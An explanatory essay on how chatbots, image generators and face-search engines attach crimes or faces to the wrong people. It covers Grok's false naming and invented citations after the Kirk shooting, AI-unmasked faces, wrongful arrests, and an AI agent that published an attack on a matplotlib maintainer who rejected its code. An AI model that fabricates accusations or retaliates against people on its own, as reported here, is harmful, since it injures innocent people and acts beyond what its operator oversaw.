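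When news is moving fast, the confusion can happen within a day. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, CBS News searched for the last person who had asked Kirk a question. Google's AI Overview identified that person as the one the FBI was looking for. The error was gone by the next morning.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions each in February 2026, all drawn from same-day BBC stories. Three AI models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 67 of them, or about one in 190 of all answers, the chatbot had attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. The rate for accusations could be quite different, because probably few of the questions were about who committed a crime, and the BBC's reporting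 is clearer than most text online.

Links to sources give less protection when a model mixes up two people than when it invents a crime. A reader who checks an invented crime will find no article about it, but a reader who checks a mix-up will find a real article about a real conviction and has to notice that it concerns somebody else.

### Repeating a rumour while it spreads

After Kirk's death, users of X accused Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was at home in Toronto, of the shooting. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report, traces the rumour to an account called Fox 11 Reno. The account, which had no connection with the Fox television station in Nevada, had previously used another name and posted only in Spanish. It seems to have existed to draw visitors to a website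 that earned advertising revenue. Mallinson apparently looked like a man the police had briefly detained.

The claim gained authority as people passed it on. Other users credited it to "Fox", and Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025), in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter’s identity in Charlie Kirk shooting*, quote a post with more than 992,000 views that credited it to Fox News. A different post, which also called Mallinson a registered Democrat, drew nearly three million views. When users asked Grok whether the story was true, one reply began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", and named him as the alleged suspect. None of those outlets had reported this, as NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) established. (NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sources.)

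Grok draws on posts on X, so the name almost certainly came from retrieval. The list of news organisations was probably partly invented, although it may have come from a post that Grok retrieved. Either way, the search supplied a false name, and the model presented it the way reliable answers are usually presented.

Breaking news makes false accusations likely. In the first hours after a killing, the police have usually named nobody, and careful news organisations write that the gunman's identity is unknown. The only pages that answer the question "Who did it?" are by people who are guessing or lying. A search engine that looks for the best match to the question may therefore favour those pages. Some website owners exploit this by publishing claims about a breaking story before reliable information is available, hoping to rank high in search results.

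Suzgun and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot's reading skill does little to stop it from naming the wrong person. They found that about 71 per cent of wrong answers came from failing to find a relevant source or from finding a different one, and that chatbots almost always extracted the correct answer when they retrieved a correct source. If a chatbot reads a false post equally well, it will extract the false name.

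Grok's replies were also inconsistent. CBS News counted ten that misidentified the suspect before officials released the real name, while others described the link to Mallinson as unconfirmed or discredited. Two people asking about the same man on the same day could get opposite answers, and neither would have known. (Ten is a minimum, since nobody outside the company could count every reply.)

Victims can also be falsely accused, as AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) shows. After gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, users circulated a genuine photograph of a survivor with blood on his face and called him a "crisis actor", meaning someone who pretends to be a victim. They then shared a Grok reply that labelled the picture as staged or fake.

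Fox 11 Reno's owner seems to have wanted money, but governments plant false stories too. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with two NewsGuard researchers to write 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although the AI summaries above some search results gave more cause for caution. Most of the narratives had been around for weeks or months, long enough for journalists to rebut them. Journalists won't yet have rebutted a false name planted an hour after a shooting, so the test probably makes chatbots look safer than they are at that point.

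### Why 300 posts can count as one

Repetition can mislead anyone who counts it as evidence. Suppose a man is one of 1,000 people who are equally likely to have committed a crime, so the odds that he did it are 1 to 999. A source then names him, and this source is ten times as likely to name a guilty man as an innocent one. We update the odds using Bayes' theorem, multiplying them by this likelihood ratio of 10, which gives 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1 per cent. Each further source multiplies the odds by 10 again only if it is independent, meaning that its author learned the name in some other way.

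| What names the man | Odds that he is guilty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One source | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| Two independent sources | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| Three independent sources | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| Four independent sources | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |
| One source and 299 copies of it | 10 to 999 | 1% |

People would have made the copies whether or not the man was guilty, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A system that treated even ten copies as independent evidence would put the odds of guilt at about ten million to one.

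These numbers overstate the chance that the accusers are right. If strangers picked a man out of a whole country because of his looks, his starting odds are much lower than 1 to 999. If he starts at one in a million, three independent sources raise his odds only to about one in a thousand. A ratio of 10 is also too high for an account like Fox 11 Reno. If its owner would have posted some name anyway to attract visitors, the post is almost no evidence that the name is right, so it barely changes the odds.

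Sources can also be partly independent. If two reporters each call the same police officer, comparing their reports can reveal that one of them misheard, but not that the officer was wrong. Estimating how many separate origins a claim has is therefore harder than removing identical posts, which would miss reworded copies of a rumour.

The calculation also suggests that Grok's imaginary citations may have done more damage than the reposts. A user who believed that CNN, the New York Times and Fox News had each verified Mallinson's name could reasonably have treated them as three independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio far above 10, and so believed the accusation. Grok's replies are also posts on X, so a later search might find one and add it to the count. Whether that happened with Mallinson is unknown.

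### Questions that assume guilt

A chatbot can name the right suspect and still produce false accusations about him. On 29 June 2025 a gunman killed two firefighters and injured another in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, and officers found the 20-year-old suspect dead at the scene. *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) describes a Grok reply about his supposed past. According to the reply, he was arrested in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife, charged with a felony, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and was placed under a no-contact order after threats against his family. One post repeating these claims received 1.8 million views.

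The sheriff's office ran a national check and found no criminal record. Its officers and the city police had dealt with Roley five times, only for trespassing and welfare checks. A lieutenant cautioned that courts sometimes seal juvenile records, but that doesn't support the claim, because Roley was an adult throughout 2024, turning 19 that May. Prosecutors and court officials in Arizona's Maricopa County, where he had lived, found no cases either.

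The no-contact order may have been based on a real one. Tuquero found reports that, according to 2015 divorce records, a court had ordered Roley's father to stay away from Roley and his mother. If Grok's search found these reports, its output turned a child the court was protecting into the person making threats, the same reversal that Hood suffered. The rest looks invented. Stories about mass shooters often mention earlier arrests, so a made-up arrest fits the pattern.

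Tuquero doesn't give the question that prompted the reply, but the wording of a question could encourage this kind of answer. "What was his criminal record?" presupposes that there was one. "How long did Brian Hood spend in prison?" would be worse, because it presupposes that an innocent man was guilty. The only correct reply is to reject its premise, and a model that tries to answer it has to make up a number.

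Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle false premises by subtly altering a fact in questions about real news events. Among the models that had answered 88 to 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent on these. The most vulnerable model accepted the false fact and based its answer on it 64 per cent of the time. The chatbot that detected the most false premises, 80 per cent, came second in accuracy to one that detected only 59 per cent but was better at finding the right article.

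This is a problem for private people, because there may be no right article to find. If nobody has written that a man was never in prison, the chatbot has to detect that nothing supports the premise that he was. Even the best chatbot in the experiment missed a fifth of false premises, although all the premises concerned events that the BBC had covered. Developers have begun to test for this themselves. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company measured resistance to false premises, and the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

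A false criminal record can harm people other than the suspect, who in the Idaho case was dead. In the false record, Roley's relatives had reported his threats and obtained a court order against him. Officials might also face anger for supposedly releasing a violent man they had never arrested. Because the name was correct, readers who checked it had a reason to trust the rest.

### How often models get people wrong

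The best-known figures on language models' errors about people come from PersonQA, a set of questions that OpenAI built from publicly available facts to elicit such errors. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) relays error rates of 16 per cent for o1, 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini. Later results suggest that newer models invent less, although the article, published in January 2026 when all three models were already old, treats these rates as a sign of the opposite.

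OpenAI's more recent tests use whole conversations. For GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, the company used prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI model with web access look for mistakes. Aigazine reports that 0.8 per cent of the claims were wrong and that 5.8 per cent of replies contained at least one major error. The second figure matters more to a person described in a reply, since one false claim of a criminal conviction can ruin them even if the rest of the reply is correct.

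By August 2026 OpenAI had three sets of prompts for measuring factual errors, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026): conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations in which users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol, the larger of the two new models, made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors on all three than the model it replaced. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter errors.

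This is real progress, but none of the three sets isolates questions about people, so a model could improve on all of them while remaining just as unreliable about private individuals. Answers about private individuals are also harder to grade. An AI grader with web access can easily check a claim about a senator, but it would find almost nothing online about a man like Holmen, and for Mallinson on the night of 10 September there were mostly false posts.

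Studies of chatbots and news have a related limitation. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on multiple-choice questions, and every question in the main test had an answer in that day's news. The chatbots chose the correct one of five options 88 per cent of the time, and the best of them about 95 per cent. When the researchers also asked one day's questions without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. People who ask who the killer is often want an answer that no honest source can give yet, so the study leaves open how often chatbots would decline to name anyone.

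Other audits concentrate on false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims then in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time. NewsGuard's figure was 18 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Each round used so few claims that the changes may not mean much, and NewsGuard picked the claims because they were spreading. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

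Full Fact's test came closest to the conditions in which rumours about people spread. From February 2026 its staff put neutrally worded questions about false claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini just before publishing their own checks, when there was often little reliable material to find. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. One version of Gemini described a video of a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton over Henry Nowak's death. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interfaces rather than the products most people use. Google added that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

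The charity also repeated its questions after publishing its article. Some chatbots then gave correct answers and cited the article, while others kept making the same mistake. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new reply included the claim that he was not the mayor.

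## How image tools attach a wrong face or name

Using an image generator with a face-search engine can lead people to accuse someone nobody had suspected. The generator can draw a face for a person whose real face is hidden, and the search engine can then compare the drawing with millions of photographs and return real people who resemble it. The drawing contains almost no information about who the hidden person is, so resembling it is no reason to suspect anyone.

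### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, shot and killed 37-year-old Renee Good in Minneapolis as she started to drive away. Bystanders filmed him. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) found that X users uploaded frames from a video and asked Grok to remove the agent's mask, and Grok generated the rest of the face.

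Several versions spread. In one the man was smiling, and in another he held his phone in both hands. According to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026), one post of such an image drew more than a million views. When Gizmodo asked Gemini about one of the fakes, Gemini answered that it was "likely a real photograph, not AI-generated". Gemini can check for the invisible watermark that Google's own image tools add, but this picture came from another company's tool.

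By late that evening the name Steve Grove was circulating with the face. Thompson (2026), in *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, traced a Facebook post from 7 January that contained the name and the face, a telephone number for the county prosecutor and a call for readers to demand Grove's prosecution.

The false identification harmed at least two men. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke on 8 January to find his Facebook pages full of accusations. He had never been to Minnesota, didn't work for ICE and never went by "Steve". He also had "20 inches of hair on my head", he told a local paper, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that he and his family received threats. Meta, which owns Facebook,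 then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, so he lost one of the places where he could deny the accusation.

The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. In one post that Hillis quotes, a user proposed finding "his address and whole history", and Grove said thousands more posts followed. People also accused the newspaper of covering up the truth, and continued to do so after reporters had identified the real agent. The newspaper called the affair a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", but the published evidence fits an ordinary rumour equally well.

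On the first day, 7 January, the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, gave a clue to the right name when she said at a press conference that a car had dragged the same agent in June. Fortune's *ICE shooter in Minneapolis identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that her department confirmed which incident she meant and that court records from that case named the injured officer as Jonathan Ross. The Star Tribune published his name on the afternoon of 8 January. The department refused to confirm it and condemned the paper for printing it. The reporters had relied on a fact that was true of only one officer, rather than a resemblance to a picture, which thousands of men would share.

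It is still unclear where the false name came from, because nobody has published the search result that would settle it. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, told the publisher that users had probably put the invented face through an image search, and Gizmodo also thought that people were running the fakes through face recognition. The gun-shop owner resembles the invented face, as Tuquero observed. But Gizmodo also suggested that the claim may have begun with the publisher's name. If so, the resemblance would be weak evidence of an image search, because people looking for a Steve Grove could have picked the one who looked most like the picture. An image search is still somewhat more likely, since anyone who started from the name would have found the much better-known publisher first.

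### What a generator puts behind a mask

Filling in a missing part of a picture is called inpainting. Most current tools do it with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. The model keeps the visible pixels, starts with noise in the gap, and removes the noise until the whole picture resembles those in its training data. The result depends on the visible pixels, the training pictures, the wording of the request and the starting noise. None of these shows the shape of this particular man's mouth or jaw, and different starting noise can produce a different face.

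The Minneapolis case prompted Cooper and Farid (2026) to run a large test of commercial tools to see whether people or software could reliably match an "unmasked" face to its true owner. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, they conclude that these faces can't be relied on to identify people. They point out that Grok had no information about the agent's face beyond what the video showed.

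Better generators will probably not change this much. *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a system that improves on standard methods by training the generator to stay close to the person's known identity, but still calls preserving identity a fundamental challenge. Small cues to identity can drift when the missing region is large, according to *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (2026). These methods can make fuller use of the eyes and brow, which narrow down who the person could be a little, but they can't recover a jaw that no camera recorded. A more realistic jaw would make the picture more convincing without making it more accurate.

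Blurred faces are a harder case, because a blur keeps some information about every part of the face. For a laboratory test in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025), researchers degraded good photographs, restored them with a diffusion model and compared them with other pictures of the same people. Restoration raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points, a large gain and a fair argument for letting specialists use such tools. But the researchers had degraded the photographs in known ways, and real security footage adds movement, odd angles and shadow. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion. It warned that a better-looking image doesn't guarantee a better match and advised agencies to record every alteration they make.

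After Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the FBI released security-camera pictures of a suspect in sunglasses, and people ran them through AI tools to see him more clearly. One widely shared surveillance photograph was an altered version of a grainy image, with facial features that Cooper and Farid describe as almost entirely fabricated. When the police arrested Tyler Robinson, some people were confused because his mugshot looked nothing like the pictures they had seen. An altered picture can lead people to suspect an innocent lookalike, and it can make it harder for people who know the real suspect to recognise him.

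Readers usually can't check whether a sharpened face is accurate, but another part of the picture sometimes shows that the sharpening is unreliable. That same month, people "enhanced" a grainy photograph of President Trump, and the result showed a huge lump on his head. Gizmodo pointed out that the American flag on his cap had become sharper but no more accurate, and the software had treated his face the same way.

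### Why a face search always returns someone

A face-search engine converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. The operator supplies a picture of the unknown person, called the probe, and the engine compares the probe's template with every template in a gallery. It gives each comparison a similarity score and sorts the results by score.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition systems, distinguishes between two search modes. In identification mode, the engine returns only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, so it may return no one. In investigation mode, as NIST (2021) defines it, the threshold is zero, so the engine returns the closest faces however poor the resemblance. If the person in the searched photo is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.

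Even with a threshold, a search of a large gallery can return many innocent people. Suppose the gallery holds 50 million people and the engine wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. (NIST compares systems that check one photograph against another at this false match rate, as charts published by the vendor ROC (2025) show.) A search would then return about 50 innocent people. If the true person is also in the gallery, there are 51 candidates, and a random pick has a 1 in 51 chance of being right. If the true person is in the gallery only half the time, the chance falls to 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent. In general, the chance is p ÷ (1 + fN), where N is the size of the gallery, f is the false match rate and p is the chance that the gallery includes the true person.

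| People in the gallery | Innocent people who match | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 8% |
| 50 million | 50 | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.05% |

The engine ranks the candidates, which helps enormously when the photograph is good. In NIST's 2018 tests, the best software failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. The technology has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates for either test.

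These results depend on the person being in the gallery and on a clear photograph. People in mugshots face the camera in good light, whereas a security camera may capture a face from above, in shadow and at low resolution. The template then reflects the angle and blur as well as the person, so the true match scores lower and may rank behind strangers. An operator can lower the threshold to include the true match, but the search then returns more innocent people. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) concludes that misplaced confidence in poor images seems to have contributed to wrongful arrests. It also notes that false positive rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or 100, so an average rate understates the risk for some people.

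An invented face is even worse, because it looks like a good photo to search with. It can be sharp, evenly lit and facing forwards, so the user can't tell from the picture that the search is unreliable. Yet the true person is barely more likely to match it than anyone else with similar eyes and brow. The engine will still put somebody at the top of the list, and that person will look strikingly like the picture because the engine ranks faces by similarity.

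One possible safeguard is to check where the top-ranked person's other gallery photographs appear in the list. They should also rank high if the match is right, and lower if that person is only a lookalike. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses this idea to judge whether the person in the probe is in the gallery at all. It won't help when the gallery has only one picture of each person.

A chatbot can also name somebody from a picture without any visible search. In July 2025, Grok replied on X to a screenshot of a TikTok video by naming the woman in it and falsely accusing her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's floods in Texas. It also made an antisemitic remark about the surname. The video was about four years old and had nothing to do with the floods. Grok had apparently taken the name from an X account that had posted cruel comments about the children, and so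 attached the woman's face to someone else's words. A patient advocate with the same name then had to explain publicly that she had not written the comments.

### What trained people do with a match

Police departments generally tell officers to treat a face-search result as a lead that needs checking. Robert Dillon's case shows how little that can achieve. Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest in August 2024 for trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The details come mostly from his side, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). (The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, represents him.)

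An officer photographed a computer screen playing the restaurant's security footage. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently ran those photographs, or ones like them, through a face search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The number measured how similar two face templates were, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage. The complaint alleges that nobody passed on the other candidates or their scores. Florida's shared police database, known as FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search would return almost 40 wrong candidates.

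The investigating officer then phoned Dillon, who denied everything, said he had never been to the town and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the crime. According to the complaint, the arrest warrant application included none of this.

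The warrant application did include the manager's choice of Dillon's photograph from a line-up of six, and presented it as a second piece of evidence. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure". But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and the police had chosen the other five because they looked like Dillon. Even if Dillon was innocent, he was therefore likely to look more like the suspect than the other five did. A witness would probably pick him whether or not he was the suspect, so in terms of Bayes' theorem her choice had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

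Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, using line-ups built around the top-ranked wrong face from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. As the gallery grew, witnesses became more likely to identify the wrong person and more confident when they did. Florida's gallery is more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested, so the effect may well be stronger in police line-ups.

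Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon in October 2024, but his mugshot stayed online. He had spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026), his lawyer says he stayed away from work for more than a month, partly because he feared someone might start a fight with him.

Police and software operators blame each other for such cases. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told WUSF that its results "are never matches" and that the responsibility lay with the officer who decided there was enough evidence for an arrest. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that FACES uses IDEMIA's algorithms. Police may therefore have accused an innocent man using a system supplied by a company at the top of NIST's rankings. It is not certain that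 the sergeant used FACES, because the amended complaint doesn't name the database and no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

By July 2026 the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face-search results. In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a line-up. In others, the police compared the pictures themselves. eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* reports that detectives in North Dakota decided a woman's face, build and hairstyle fitted their suspect, although she had no ties to North Dakota. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail awaiting extradition. New York police arrested a man in April 2025 who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds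 heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers.

The Jacksonville sheriff's office has faced further cases. It had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina, and he spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft he had not committed, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Payne's (2026) *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* describes a man who lost $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter because of the mistake. A judge ordered the record erased, but a police report survived.

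A false match can also spread among professionals. Yu and Wessler describe how somebody on an email list for police and private investigators ran a bank's security picture through face recognition and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. Because they did not learn that the match came from software, one program's guess looked like the judgement of several people. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021.

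### What this implies for amateurs

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without a machine's suggestion. Ordinary observers make errors in 10 to 30 per cent of judgements about whether two pictures show the same person, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Candidate lists are harder to judge because the software has already removed everyone who looks obviously different. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave participants lists drawn from a large database of passport photographs. The participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better than both by about 20 percentage points, but were still often wrong.

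So amateurs are probably no worse than most police officers at comparing faces, but they have fewer ways to discover a mistake. Dillon's investigator could have checked the scar, the restaurant's earlier footage and the records of who had ordered the food. A stranger on X can't get most of that evidence, and is usually in a hurry in the hours after a shooting. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* finds that people rely more on a machine's answer when they are short of time.

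The 15 arrest cases can't be used to estimate how often face searches go wrong, for police or anyone else. Nobody has published the number of searches behind them, and an error may stay unknown if the person accepts a plea or never learns that software was involved. The cases also don't show that face searches are useless as leads, since police can test a lead in private and discard it, as officers presumably have in many unreported cases. The people who posted Steven Grove's name did so without checking it. He told reporters that he had spent 7 January in his shop or at home, but the accusation was already public by then.

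## How an accusation leaves the conversation and spreads

An AI system's accusation can start a cascade only once it reaches people who didn't ask the question. Someone may post a screenshot of a private chat, or a chatbot may reply in public. A search engine may show a summary to everyone who types the name, and a crime app may send an alert to a whole city. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, may publish the accusation on its own.

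### What a screenshot leaves out

A true statement can become an accusation when it loses its context, as happened in a Las Vegas case that involved no AI. On 14 August 2023 a driver killed Andreas Probst, a 64-year-old retired police chief, as he rode his bicycle. Four days later the Las Vegas Review-Journal published reporter Sabrina Schnur's interview with his family under the headline "Retired police chief killed in bike crash remembered for laugh ...". A video then emerged, apparently filmed by a passenger in the car, showing that the driver had hit Probst on purpose. By the end of August the 17-year-old driver faced a murder charge.

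In mid-September, while the video was circulating widely, somebody posted the August headline and suggested that the paper had covered up a murder. According to *An Elon Musk tweet uncorked a 'firehose of hatred'* (Bauder, 2023), the abuse grew enormously after Musk asked his 157 million followers where the media outrage was. Strangers found posts Schnur had written as a teenager, and she temporarily moved out of her apartment.

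The headline was a fair description of what the paper knew on 18 August. What the screenshot removed was the date, or at least the fact that the date came before the video. Anyone could have restored it by looking up the article, but the paper's executive editor, Glenn Cook, said that the mob "took no effort to fact-check". His editors then tried to calm things down by changing "bike crash" to "hit-and-run" in the online archive. Cook said this made matters worse. One likely reason is that the page no longer matched the screenshot, so anyone who did check it found what looked like a cover-up. (The Tripathi family's deleted Facebook page had the same effect in 2013.)

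A screenshot of a chatbot's answer may leave out the date, the question, the earlier messages and any links below the answer. Other people can't look up a private chat to see what is missing, as they could look up the article behind a headline. If a user asked for a crime story about a neighbour and cropped out the request, the result could look like a factual answer. Asking the chatbot again wouldn't settle the matter, because it may answer differently.

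### Who could still stop it

| Exit | Context that readers lose | Who can still stop the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of a private chat | The question, the rest of the conversation, the links | The person who asked, until they post it, and then only the platform |
| Public chatbot reply | Little at first, but a copied reply loses the thread | The chatbot's developer and the platform, which can delete the reply |
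| Search summary | Which statement came from which page, and about whom | The search company |
| Automated crime alert | Who supplied the name and how sure they were | The app's owner, before sending |
| Agent that publishes by itself | Whether any person wrote, read or approved the post | The agent's operator and the site that hosts the post |

People can also share a public reply as a screenshot, which might reach others who never opened the original thread. The Quint describes an argument on X about Indian schools in which a woman answered her critics with a screenshot of a Grok reply that supported her. Another user then put the question to Perplexity, a rival chatbot.

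Most public replies reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges between X users and Grok from March to May 2025, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. But a median can't show what happens under a post that millions of people are reading, where false accusations do most of their damage. About 12 per cent of the exchanges touched on crime, and the paper's examples of users' questions include "Who is in this picture?"

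A false search summary can spread without anyone sharing it, because the search company generates it for each person who searches for the name. It can reach every employer or promoter who looks the person up, while the accused person has no reason to know about it. Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert this way. Only the search company can correct the summary for everyone, but a reader can still prevent the harm by calling the person before acting.

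An alert also reaches its whole audience at once, and deleting it doesn't make anyone forget it. The closest example is the Citizen case of 2021, but there the company's staff helped choose the name. If the process were automated, no employee would have a last chance to object before the alert went out. A program that wrote alerts from police radio could also mishear a name, as a human listener did in Boston. Evidence is lacking on how often automated alerts name the wrong person, so the danger is inferred rather than measured.

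### The agent that published an attack

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a code-sharing site, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which called him prejudiced (Willison, 2026). *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 11 February and records that the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and contained claims he disputes.

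The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. Its operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's own blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's instructions, a page of plain English, included "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", but nothing about attacking anyone.

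It is well established that the account published the post, but less certain whether a person ordered it. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote it without being told to, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. On The Shamblog he shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction during those hours. The rest of the case for autonomy depends heavily on an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part, so 75 per cent may be a little high.

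Even by the operator's own account, they could have stopped the post but had set up the agent to act without asking them. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. After the post went up, the operator left the agent running for six days. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

Shambaugh was accused of prejudice, not a crime, and he doesn't report threats from strangers. He was also unusually well prepared. He knew that the writer was a program and not an obsessive person who might come to his home, he had already had his personal details removed from the companies that sell them, and he had time to publish a reply. He found clues to where the operator lives but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch-hunt. That was wise, because a crowd looking for the operator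 might well have found the wrong person.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then added a second error by publishing an article about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and its reporter apologised. The editors and the named reporter had something to lose by leaving the error in place, but it is not clear that the agent's anonymous operator did.

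### Why people copy, and how a chatbot can copy its copiers

Sensible people can repeat a false accusation. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how such people can all copy one another's mistake. They called this an informational cascade.

Suppose a man is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and people decide in turn whether to accuse him. Each has their own clue, which is right two times out of three. They can see what earlier people decided, but not the clues those people had. Ann goes first and follows her clue. Ben follows his if it agrees with Ann's decision. If it doesn't, he tosses a coin, because the two clues cancel out.

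If Ann and Ben both accuse the man, Carol will too, even if her own clue points to his innocence. Ann's accusation doubles the odds of guilt, to 2 to 1. Ben's is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.25, to 2.5 to 1. Carol's clue halves them to 1.25 to 1, which still favors guilt. Everyone after her faces the same choice and also accuses him, so Carol's accusation and all the later ones add no evidence to the first two.

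In this example the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 29 per cent of the time, barely better than the 33 per cent for a single person relying on one clue. If 100 people had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

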